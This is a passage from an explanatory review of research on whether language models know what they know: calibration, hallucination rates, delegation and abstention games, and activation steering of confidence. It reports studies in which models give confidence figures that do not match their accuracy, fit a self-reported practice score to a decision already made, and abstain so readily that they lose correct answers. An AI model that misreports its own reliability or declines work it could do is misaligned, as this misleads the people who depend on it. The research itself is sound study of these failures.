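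Sampling takes a lot of computation. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question to estimate entropy, and grouping answers by meaning takes even more. Sampling also fails to reveal any mistake the model makes consistently. If all five attempts had named John Adams, the second president, the semantic entropy would be zero and the model would look certain. The tiger agent has the same problem when it judges its hearing by how well the sounds agree.

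Correct answers can also differ from one another. Larger models solved more of the Python problems, but often in several different ways, so entropy predicted success less well as the models improved. Grouping the programs by meaning would help in principle, but it is much harder to tell whether two programs do the same thing than whether two names refer to Jefferson.

Steyvers and Peters compare the sampling approach to a theory that people's sense of certainty comes from how consistent the candidate answers in their minds are.

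Verbal confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is, as in "Thomas Jefferson, 90%". Asking adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. But the model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the 60% chance that the model would name Jefferson. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a verbal version of P(IK), in which the model chose a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped it would transfer better to new tasks when given a few worked examples, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they used the extra output instead.

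### Reasoning models

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 to state their confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The models were typically overconfident, often giving figures above 85% for wrong answers, even though writing out intermediate steps before answering might be expected to help them notice gaps in their knowledge.

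The four models looked well calibrated on easy tests and poorly calibrated on hard ones, as one would expect if their confidence hardly varied. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its calibration error is 2 percentage points on a test where it gets 88% right and 50 points on a test where it gets 40% right. For three of the models, accuracy and calibration error moved in almost exactly opposite directions across the five tests. The link was weaker for the fourth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

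Mei and colleagues also varied how long two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, could reason. They conclude in their abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their detailed results are mixed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly while calibration error rose much more. One explanation is that reasoning can remove logical uncertainty, because the answer to a science problem may follow from what the model has already learned. Reasoning can't recover a date the model never learned, though it may produce more arguments for a wrong one.

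In one example, a model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from a rough idea of their careers and gave 75% confidence. The correct year was 1969. When a fresh session reviewed the reasoning for flaws, it lowered the confidence to 20%. Across the three hardest tests, this kind of review generally improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The improvement may not reflect better self-knowledge, because a request to find flaws could lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That would improve any overconfident model's calibration without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

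*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Each of 33 models answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.498, no better than chance, for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects (average AUROC 0.750) and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662).

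A model's AUROC can improve because it becomes better at doubting its mistakes, or because it stops making the mistakes it was most confident about. The AUROC alone doesn't show which happened. Cacioli found examples of both by following the questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. The AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. The newer model still got most of those questions wrong, but its average confidence on them fell from 89% to 81%. The AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly. It also made 32 new mistakes, and its average confidence on them was 91%.

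Verbal confidence also depends heavily on how researchers ask for it and record it. Twenty of the models had also taken a test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. Their AUROC rankings on the two tests were uncorrelated, though the questions differed as well as the format. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B's confidence seemed to barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. The software had failed to find a confidence figure for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 for each. On the genuine responses, the AUROC was 0.800. All of Cacioli's results come from one prompt, which did not ask the models to reason step by step.

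Other work suggests that reasoning can make discrimination worse. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made their self-assessment less accurate. Training smaller models to copy the reasoning of larger ones also weakened their discrimination.

### How often leading models guess

Another approach is to let models decline to answer and see when they do. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, developed at Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The test originally had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The models had no documents or search tools, and the prompt told them that admitting they didn't know was better than giving a wrong answer.

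A separate model grades each response as correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). Using the number of responses of each kind, Jackson and colleagues define

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model got 90 of 100 questions right, answered five incorrectly and declined five, its rate would be 50%, although only five of its 95 answers were wrong.

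When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 3,000 remain. On this harder set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54.

Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. The lowest on the current list are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's autumn announcements gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, answered more questions correctly than any other model on the list, but its published accuracy and net score imply a hallucination rate of about 69%.

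The hallucination rate measures willingness to guess more directly than it measures calibration, as two of these models and two invented ones show. Both invented models would get 60% of the questions right if they answered all of them. One declines 90% of the questions at random. The other answers every question and gives 60% confidence for each answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. The real models' shares are approximate and, where necessary, calculated from the published scores.

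| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Declines 90% at random | 6% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 2 |
| Always 60% sure, always answers | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 20 |

A model that declines at random can have a very low hallucination rate without knowing which of its answers are right, while a perfectly calibrated model can have the worst possible rate. On the net score, a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point, which would lower that threshold to one-third. But the prompt doesn't include the penalty, so two models with the same knowledge and confidence could get very different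 hallucination rates by setting different thresholds.

In an earlier version of the ranking, for example, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The grading also ignores degrees of confidence. If a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, under the grader's instructions that answer counts as not attempted, even if one of the two is right.

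The hallucination rate is better evidence of self-knowledge when it is read alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A model that had begun declining to answer at random would have lost correct answers too. So GPT-6 Astra probably declines mostly where it would have been wrong, unless it also knows more and that gain happens to offset the correct answers it lost by declining. The questions changed before GPT-6.2 Astra was tested, so its rate of 59% doesn't show that this progress has reversed.

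### From answers to actions

An agent's success depends on things that haven't happened yet, including its own later actions, while a factual question already has an answer and a single response shows whether the model was right. For example, before an agent looks up the rodeo hall of fame on the web, it has to estimate whether it will find a good source and understand it, whereas P(IK) rose to 78% only after someone else had found the article. Researchers have since extended P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that an agent will succeed at a whole task.

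A model's estimate of whether it knows the answer is likely to be least reliable on tasks that are hard or unlike those in its training, which is where an agent with an open-ended goal needs it most. Liu and colleagues report that models have particular trouble predicting how difficult such tasks are.

The agent also has to predict which of its mistakes it will notice. Suppose the software agent is 80% sure of the name of a function in the payment library and 80% sure that the library records amounts in cents. A factual test would count an error on either one equally. But if the agent gets the name wrong, the program will probably crash on its first run, and the agent can fix it in a minute. If it is wrong about the cents, every test it writes may contain the same mistake and pass, and the project will charge customers the wrong amounts.

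## Tests of whether models act on their confidence

A model's stated confidence of 90% in an answer may reflect an internal signal of its reliability, or it may be the figure a person would typically give for that sort of question. A model's training text is full of people expressing doubt and certainty, so it can imitate both without having such a signal. For this reason, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) examines models' behavior instead of their self-reports.

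In one of Ackerman's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 had to decide whether to answer a question or hand it to a teammate. Its prompt contained the teammate's results on 50 practice questions but not its own. In one explanation it volunteered, the model gave its own score as 11 out of 50 and handed the question over. In another, it gave its score as 32 out of 50 and kept the question. It seems to have chosen the score to fit the decision, or the other way round.

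### Letting the subject opt out

Researchers can't ask animals to rate their confidence, so they let the animal decline a hard trial and check whether it declines the ones it would probably have got wrong. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton (2009) describes an experiment he published in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set. On some trials, before the set appeared, the monkey could either take the test and get a favourite reward if it chose correctly, or decline and get a less attractive reward for certain. On other trials, it had to take the test.

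The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they were forced to take. They declined tests more often after longer delays, and overwhelmingly when Hampton had shown them no image to remember.

The usual objection is that an animal may opt out because a trial looks hard, without any access to its own doubt. Hampton describes a dolphin that learned to press one paddle for a 2,100-hertz tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin pressed it mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. It may have felt unsure, or it may have learned that tones in that range rarely brought a reward. A listener who knew nothing about the dolphin could have made the same choices. The dolphin may also have pressed the third paddle by default because the tone didn't prompt either answer strongly enough, which psychologists call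 response competition.

The monkey experiment avoids response competition because the monkeys chose before they saw the test. An image's appearance is generally harder to rule out as a cue. Critics cited in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* argue that a subject could do well on such memory tests by opting out whenever an image looks complicated. That wouldn't explain why the monkeys declined the test when they had been shown no image. Hampton tentatively concludes that they were probably monitoring their own memory.

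Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own thinking. They add that being uncertain differs from knowing that one is uncertain, and that the two are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone. An agent can often manage without knowing that it is uncertain, as the tiger agent does when it only counts sounds.

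### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman adapted the opt-out test for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees 50 practice questions with its own answers, not marked right or wrong, and a record of which questions an imaginary teammate got right. It then gets new questions one at a time and either answers each itself or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the two to get as many right as possible, so the model gains nothing by stating its confidence convincingly.

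Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current models. The questions came from GPQA and SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Every model had already answered them in a baseline test, which showed whether the questions it later passed on were ones it tended to get wrong.

A model could imitate the dolphin by passing on every long question, or every question about chemistry. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's subject, its length, the share of its characters that were not letters and, depending on the set, the type of answer or a human rating of difficulty. Models whose token probabilities are available also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right. Ackerman then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two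 variables are related after removing what other variables explain. A value of 0 means no remaining relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

With these controls, the correlation between getting a question right at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game was never higher than 0.3. Many models had a statistically significant correlation on some question sets, but few had one on all four. Newer models generally did better.

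To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a model knows half the answers and passes on half the questions. Ignoring the controls, a correlation of 0.3 would mean it keeps 65% of the questions it knows and 35% of those it doesn't. With a teammate who gets half the questions right, the team would score 57.5%, compared with 50% for either player alone. In the actual game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above the better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their better player.

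A model's decisions can correlate weakly with correctness even if it uses its confidence well, because its confidence may be a poor guide to which answers are right. Ackerman therefore also compared each decision with the entropy of the model's baseline answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several options. This was possible only for multiple-choice questions and models whose token probabilities were available. The correlation with entropy reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, whose decisions correlated more strongly with its uncertainty than with its mistakes.

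Some models were also biased towards answering or passing. Some hardly ever passed on a question, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer. Grok 3 had the opposite bias and passed questions to a teammate who had got only 5 out of 50 right. Models also misread the surface cues. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted passing were features of questions the models were better at. For example, several models were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

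The response-competition objection also applies to the game, because the option to pass competes with the possible answers for the same next token. A model might therefore pass simply because no answer has a high probability. In a stricter version, selected models first output only their decision, then received the question again if they had chosen to answer it. The correlation with entropy shrank but generally remained. Unlike the monkeys, though, the models had the test question when they decided, so they could have worked towards an answer internally.

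Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were. In most comparisons, these ratings followed the surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than the game decisions did. This supports testing models by their decisions, but it doesn't establish what the models are responding to. A model may have learned in training that it is bad at a certain type of question, and no list of controls covers every cue. There is also evidence that much of a model's confidence is shared with other models, which these controls would not account for.

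### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

An agent may know that it is likely to be right without knowing what it will answer. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question from its baseline test again and is told, perhaps falsely, that its earlier answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. It isn't told what the earlier answer was, so to reliably avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have answered.

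Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording of a prompt has changed. As a comparison, Ackerman used a neutral message that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. If a model changes a share $g$ of its answers in the game and a share $n$ after the neutral message, its score is

$$\frac{g-n}{1-n}.$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% in the game would score 0.5. At best, the models changed about half as much as they should have.

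A model could raise its score without predicting itself, by guessing at random, choosing options it considers implausible or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these. A random guesser's new answers to questions it had originally got wrong would be right no more often than chance. Most models did better than that. A model that avoids its first choice should tend to pick its second. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, GPT-4o picked its second choice for 73% of the answers it changed on the factual questions and 44% on the science questions, compared with 33% by chance. A more erratic model should spread its probability more widely across the options. Of the 12 models that Ackerman could check in full, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both question sets.

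These models were more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it. That fits poorly with the idea that they predict their own answers, because an answer should be easiest to predict, and so to avoid, when the model is sure of it. Perhaps the message makes the model's first choice less probable, by enough to displace a weak favourite but not a strong one. That would take some sensitivity to its own leanings, but much less than simulating its own behaviour would.

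### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

These correlations don't show whether confidence causes the decision or merely accompanies it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervening, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In the first phase, four models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, adjusted with a temperature correction fitted on a separate 1,000 questions. The second phase added a fifth option, for abstaining. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal activations, and in the fourth they told the models how confident they had to be before answering.

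When it had to answer, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The confidence recorded in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. This effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the strongest measure of the question's subject and wording. The difficulty score was GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the answer options shuffled, so it measured what GPT-4o knows more than how hard the question is for everyone.

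The relationship with confidence was gradual. If $c$ is the model's confidence from the first phase, the published coefficients give

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.75-4.87c)}}.$$

By this formula, which uses confidence alone, GPT-4o declines 69% of questions when it is 40% confident and 24% when it is 80% confident. It is equally likely to answer or decline at 56% confidence, which works as an implicit threshold. Kumaran and colleagues estimate the threshold at about 77%, from a fit that also includes question difficulty. Difficulty added little to the prediction, so it is unclear why the two figures are so far apart, and 77% is best treated as a rough estimate.

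Abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Comparing the two phases suggests that it would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right. So although GPT-4o acted on its confidence, its abstentions probably prevented more correct answers than mistakes.

The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. Models were told that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and were advised to choose the fifth option if none was clearly correct, although every question had a correct answer. A model could therefore have abstained because it believed all four options were wrong, rather than because it doubted its own knowledge. This distinction matters because Kadavath and colleagues had found that "none of the above" disrupts the calibration of language models.

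### Steering the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes on the way from its input to its output. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed pattern to these numbers while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights Google has published.

To find a pattern for confidence, they used a separate set of questions with the abstain option included. They kept only the cases that Gemma answered correctly and ranked them by the gap between the probabilities of its best answer and of abstaining. They took 25 cases with a large gap and 25 with a small one, averaged each group's activations at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the resulting pattern, or steering vector, should make the model act more confidently,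 and subtracting it should do the opposite.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steered results are averages over 11 layers in the middle of the network, steered one at a time. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from a third to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Steering changed how willing Gemma was to answer, and the questions it declined under low-confidence steering were not much harder for it than the rest.

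This is good evidence that something in those activations helps cause abstention, but it is less certain that this something is confidence. An intervention that makes the tiger agent open a door sooner might have raised its belief that the door is safe, or lowered the lead it requires before opening. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to shifted confidence and 26.2% to a changed rule for turning confidence into a decision.

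The problem is that the intermediate quantity, the shift in confidence, is close to the decision itself on a finer scale. The researchers defined this shift as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. If steering had only made the model more inclined to output "5", the number of the abstain option, the analysis would still have shown a large shift in confidence. The percentages are also not true shares of the total effect. The estimated effects through shifted confidence, a changed rule and other routes are −0.55, −0.22 and −0.32, which add up to −1.09, while the total effect is −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the curved scale on which they measured abstention.

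The steering vector has the same ambiguity. Kumaran and colleagues built it from trials with an abstain option because steering usually works best with vectors taken from the setting where they will be used, and because they wanted the form of confidence that takes part in the decision. But the chosen answer had an average probability of 64% in the high-confidence group and 29% in the low-confidence group, while abstaining had an average probability of 12% and 27%, respectively. The difference between the groups therefore mixes "sure of the answer" with "disinclined to abstain", and either part could have produced the result.

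A cleaner test would take the steering vector from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, and see whether it still changed abstention in the second. It would also help to know whether steering changes the confidence Gemma states in words. Kumaran and colleagues did read first-phase activations, without altering them. A simple linear probe at the last token before the answer predicted both the model's answer probability and its stated confidence fairly well. The same activations predicted later abstention better than those two measures combined, even though Gemma hadn't yet seen an option to abstain. The researchers don't know what the extra information is. This result makes it more plausible that Gemma forms something like a judgment in advance, but also that its abstention depends partly on something other than confidence.

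### Following a stated threshold

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to control how cautious each model was. They told each model to estimate silently the chance that its answer was right, to answer if that chance was above a given threshold, and otherwise to output "5" to seek advice from an all-knowing model. They repeated the 1,000 questions with thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

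All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and less often when their first-phase confidence was high. For GPT-4o, the two effects were about equally strong. None of the models followed the instruction closely. If a model is 80% confident, it should answer at any threshold below 80% and abstain at any threshold above it. The table gives the threshold at which each model, when 80% confident, abstains half the time. The last column, calculated from the published fits, shows how much the threshold must rise for the model to go from abstaining 20% of the time to 80%. For a model that followed the instruction perfectly, these two values would be 80% and zero.

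| Model | Abstained when free to choose | Threshold for abstaining half the time | Rise needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 46% | 86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 54% | 46 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 76% | 109 |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 67% | 81 |

GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even when the instructions required only 46% confidence to answer. The threshold at which DeepSeek abstained half the time was nearly ideal, but at a fixed level of confidence, even moving the threshold across its full range would not raise its abstention rate from 20% to 80%. This weak response to the threshold may be partly due to the measurement, since the confidence recorded in the first phase isn't exactly the confidence a model has when it reads a different prompt.

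The behaviour also depended on wording. GPT-4o's prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They had already dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. The finding that confidence guides abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain often enough to study, under prompts that get them to abstain.

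### What stated confidence adds

After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its answer again and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the token probabilities. Yet in all four models, adding the ratings to the token probabilities and other controls improved predictions of when the model would abstain. This held both when models were free to abstain and when they had a threshold to follow, though the gain for DeepSeek with a threshold was tiny.

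Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models evaluate their answers in a way that the answer probabilities don't fully capture, and that models may be able to use this extra information to detect errors. The first part is reasonable, because verbal confidence is a cruder measure and should have added nothing if token probabilities were all that mattered. The claim about errors goes further than the data. Showing that models detect errors this way would require verbal confidence to improve predictions of which answers are wrong, but the experiment shows only that it improves predictions of which questions a model declines. General caution about certain topics could lower a model's rating and make it abstain, even if it were no more likely to be wrong. The researchers controlled for topic, but the ten summary measures they used captured only 23% of the variation in their numerical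 representation of the questions.

Ackerman similarly found that surface cues often influenced a model's decisions at least as much as its own uncertainty did. Verbal confidence may still help predict what a model will do, even though it is poor evidence of what the model knows.

### From abstaining to stopping or asking

The models in Kumaran and colleagues' main tests had to reply with a single number and no written reasoning. That makes the decision easy to study, because all the uncertainty affects the choice of one token. A software agent's uncertainty, by contrast, is spread over hours of reading, editing and testing. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether their kind of steering would work on a long chain of reasoning, or whether the same process governs decisions to backtrack, verify a step or give up.

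Some of the confidence may also come from the multiple-choice format. The researchers could not predict Gemma's answer probability or its stated confidence from its activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared. An agent deciding whether to attempt a rewrite of the payment module has no finished rewrites to compare. Ackerman's results are more encouraging here, because models did about as well on short-answer questions as on multiple-choice ones, though not very well on either.

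In all these experiments, the researchers also explicitly offered the model the option to abstain each time. A software agent isn't offered that choice after each line of code, so it has to notice for itself when to stop. A model that responds sensibly to an explicit choice may still carry on when it isn't given one.

Abstaining also ends the model's work on a problem, whereas asking a question brings back information. In the fourth phase, abstention was described as seeking advice, but the model received none and faced no penalty for asking. The Delegate Game is closer to real work because the model has to compare its own chances of answering correctly with those of a teammate whose record it has seen. But the model still learns nothing from the teammate that it can use on the next question.

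If the software agent is only 60% sure that the payment library records amounts in cents, an 80% threshold would stop it from proceeding, but wouldn't determine whether it should spend a minute reading the documentation or wait a day for the owner. The tiger agent faces such a choice whenever it decides whether to listen again, but neither Ackerman nor Kumaran and colleagues tested a model on this kind of choice.

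## A test of whether confidence is about the model or about the question

A language model can predict many of its own mistakes from how hard the questions are. Most people would guess that language models do better on the capital of France than on the year a sculptor received a particular commission. A model that relies on this kind of information will often abstain on questions it would get wrong, and get a good AUROC, even if it has no information specific to itself. The steering experiments don't show whether Gemma's confidence was about itself or about the question, because the signal that made it abstain could have been an estimate of general difficulty.

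Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test whether a model's confidence is about the model itself or about the question. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, for each item and without attempting it, whether that particular model can do it. The judgment must contain information beyond what it shares with other models' judgments.

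The items came from six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), LegalBench (contracts), MATH and Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming). The researchers asked each model whether it could answer correctly without help such as a source passage or a worked solution, then compared its yes-or-no replies with its actual results.

### One ranking, different thresholds

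Suppose two models rank ten questions from easiest to hardest in exactly the same order. When asked whether they can answer each question, A replies yes to the easiest eight and B replies yes to the easiest three. Their replies differ on half the questions, and the ordinary correlation between them is only 0.33. But in every disagreement A replies yes and B replies no, which suggests that the models differ only in how confident they must be to reply yes.

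Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each model has a continuous confidence signal with a bell-shaped distribution, and that the model answers yes when the signal passes its threshold. It then estimates how closely the two models' signals are related. In this example, the estimate would be close to 1. Factor analysis uses these correlations for all pairs of models to calculate how much of the variation a single shared ranking could explain.

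One factor explained 55% of the variation in confidence on SQuAD. Moran and Whiting conclude that models answering factual questions share one scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their thresholds. The evidence for a single scale is weaker on the other knowledge tests. The first factor explained 48% on MMLU-Pro and 36% on LegalBench, where a second factor explained another 31%. Some of the extra factors may be artefacts, since the method gives noisy estimates for models that answer yes almost always or almost never. The data from the mathematics and programming tests violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

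The models tend to fail on the same questions, so a shared scale of confidence isn't a fault in itself. But that scale only loosely matches the scale of success. On SQuAD, the two had a correlation of 0.59 across all questions, but only 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions that nearly all models got right or wrong, or on which nearly all gave the same confidence judgment. Removing extreme cases lowers most correlations somewhat, but the removed questions are also the ones where a warning is least needed.

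### When two models disagree

If model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't, A should do better than B on that question, provided each model's confidence reflects its own strengths. Pairwise calibration measures whether this happens. For each question, Moran and Whiting subtract B's confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) from A's, and B's result from A's. They then measure how the two differences correlate across questions, using Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation.

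The reasoning is easiest to follow with covariance, a simpler measure of how two quantities vary together. If $c$ is a model's confidence and $p$ its result, then

$$\text{cov}(c_A - c_B,\; p_A - p_B) = \bigl[\text{cov}(c_A,p_A) + \text{cov}(c_B,p_B)\bigr] - \bigl[\text{cov}(c_A,p_B) + \text{cov}(c_B,p_A)\bigr].$$

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the second how well it predicts the other model's. If confidence reflects only general difficulty, and the same questions are hard for both models, the brackets cancel and the pairwise score is zero, even though each model's confidence can still predict its own mistakes well.

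The average score was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These scores are small. Suppose two equally accurate models differ in confidence on 40% of questions and in results on 40%. With a score of 0.037, when exactly one model says yes and exactly one is right, it would be the same model about 55% of the time.

Differences in overall ability can produce even this signal. Suppose B says no to every question and gets every question wrong. The pair's score then depends only on A, and A can do well by saying yes to questions that are generally easy. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the signal disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

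### Solving the problem to find out

The MATH signal came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had reasoning training and the other did not. These mixed pairs had a median score of 0.129, while pairs of the same type showed no significant signal. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it right away and reported how that had gone. Moran and Whiting exclude this from their definition because the model is using the ability instead of assessing it in advance.

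Trying a problem can be a good way for an agent to learn whether it can solve it. The tiger agent listens before it opens a door, and a software agent might repair one function before offering to rewrite the payment module. Whether an attempt is worthwhile depends on how much time and effort it takes, whether the agent can undo it, and whether the agent can tell if it worked. An agent loses little by spending a minute on algebra, but it could lose much more by testing a change on a live payment system.

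The results also give some reason to doubt that attempting a problem gives a model much information about its own weaknesses. If it did, two reasoning models with different weaknesses should have shown a pairwise signal too. Perhaps they solved too many of the same problems for the signal to appear, or perhaps each was confident in its wrong answers. The researchers also detected these attempts with a rough rule that counted features such as mathematical notation and numbered steps, and they had no verified examples to test it on.

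### Predicting errors from surface features

Single yes-or-no replies could hide self-knowledge, because a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure may both answer yes. Moran and Whiting chose this format partly because companies often withhold token probabilities and because models use graded scales differently. As a check, they took one or two typical models on each benchmark, asked each question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a graded measure.

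They compared this with the average of all the models' single replies, and with a simple statistical classifier. The classifier used features such as question length and the number of hedging words and phrases like "wait" in the reasoning a model wrote before answering yes or no. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model would be right.

| Benchmark and model | Own yes-rate | All models' average | Classifier, question only | Classifier, question and reasoning |
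|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

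The classifier beat the models' own judgments on three of the six benchmarks (LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro), and won one of the two SQuAD comparisons and lost the other. Moran and Whiting infer that models write down useful information and then fail to use it. That is partly right, since adding the reasoning text improved the classifier on the first three benchmarks. But the researchers had also trained the classifier on a record of which answers were right, which the models didn't have. On LegalBench, the classifier beat Gemini Flash even with only the question as input.

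The all-models average predicted a model's success better than the model's own repeated judgments in six of the seven rows, and essentially tied in the other. So the extra detail from repeated sampling revealed little private knowledge, at least in these few models.

Graded ratings can be informative. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium rate their confidence on a five-point scale after simple two-way judgments, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. They scored the ratings with meta-d′, a measure from psychology that takes account of how good the model is at the task. In every case, the ratings reflected more than half of the available information, but not all of it. A model could achieve this by recognising sentences that every model finds ambiguous, so the result doesn't contradict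 Moran and Whiting's.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves. The researchers trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether a number would be even. The models had to make these predictions without reasoning in writing first. The researchers then gave a second model the same amount of training on the first model's behaviour. If only the training data mattered, the second model should have predicted the first model's responses as well as the first model did.

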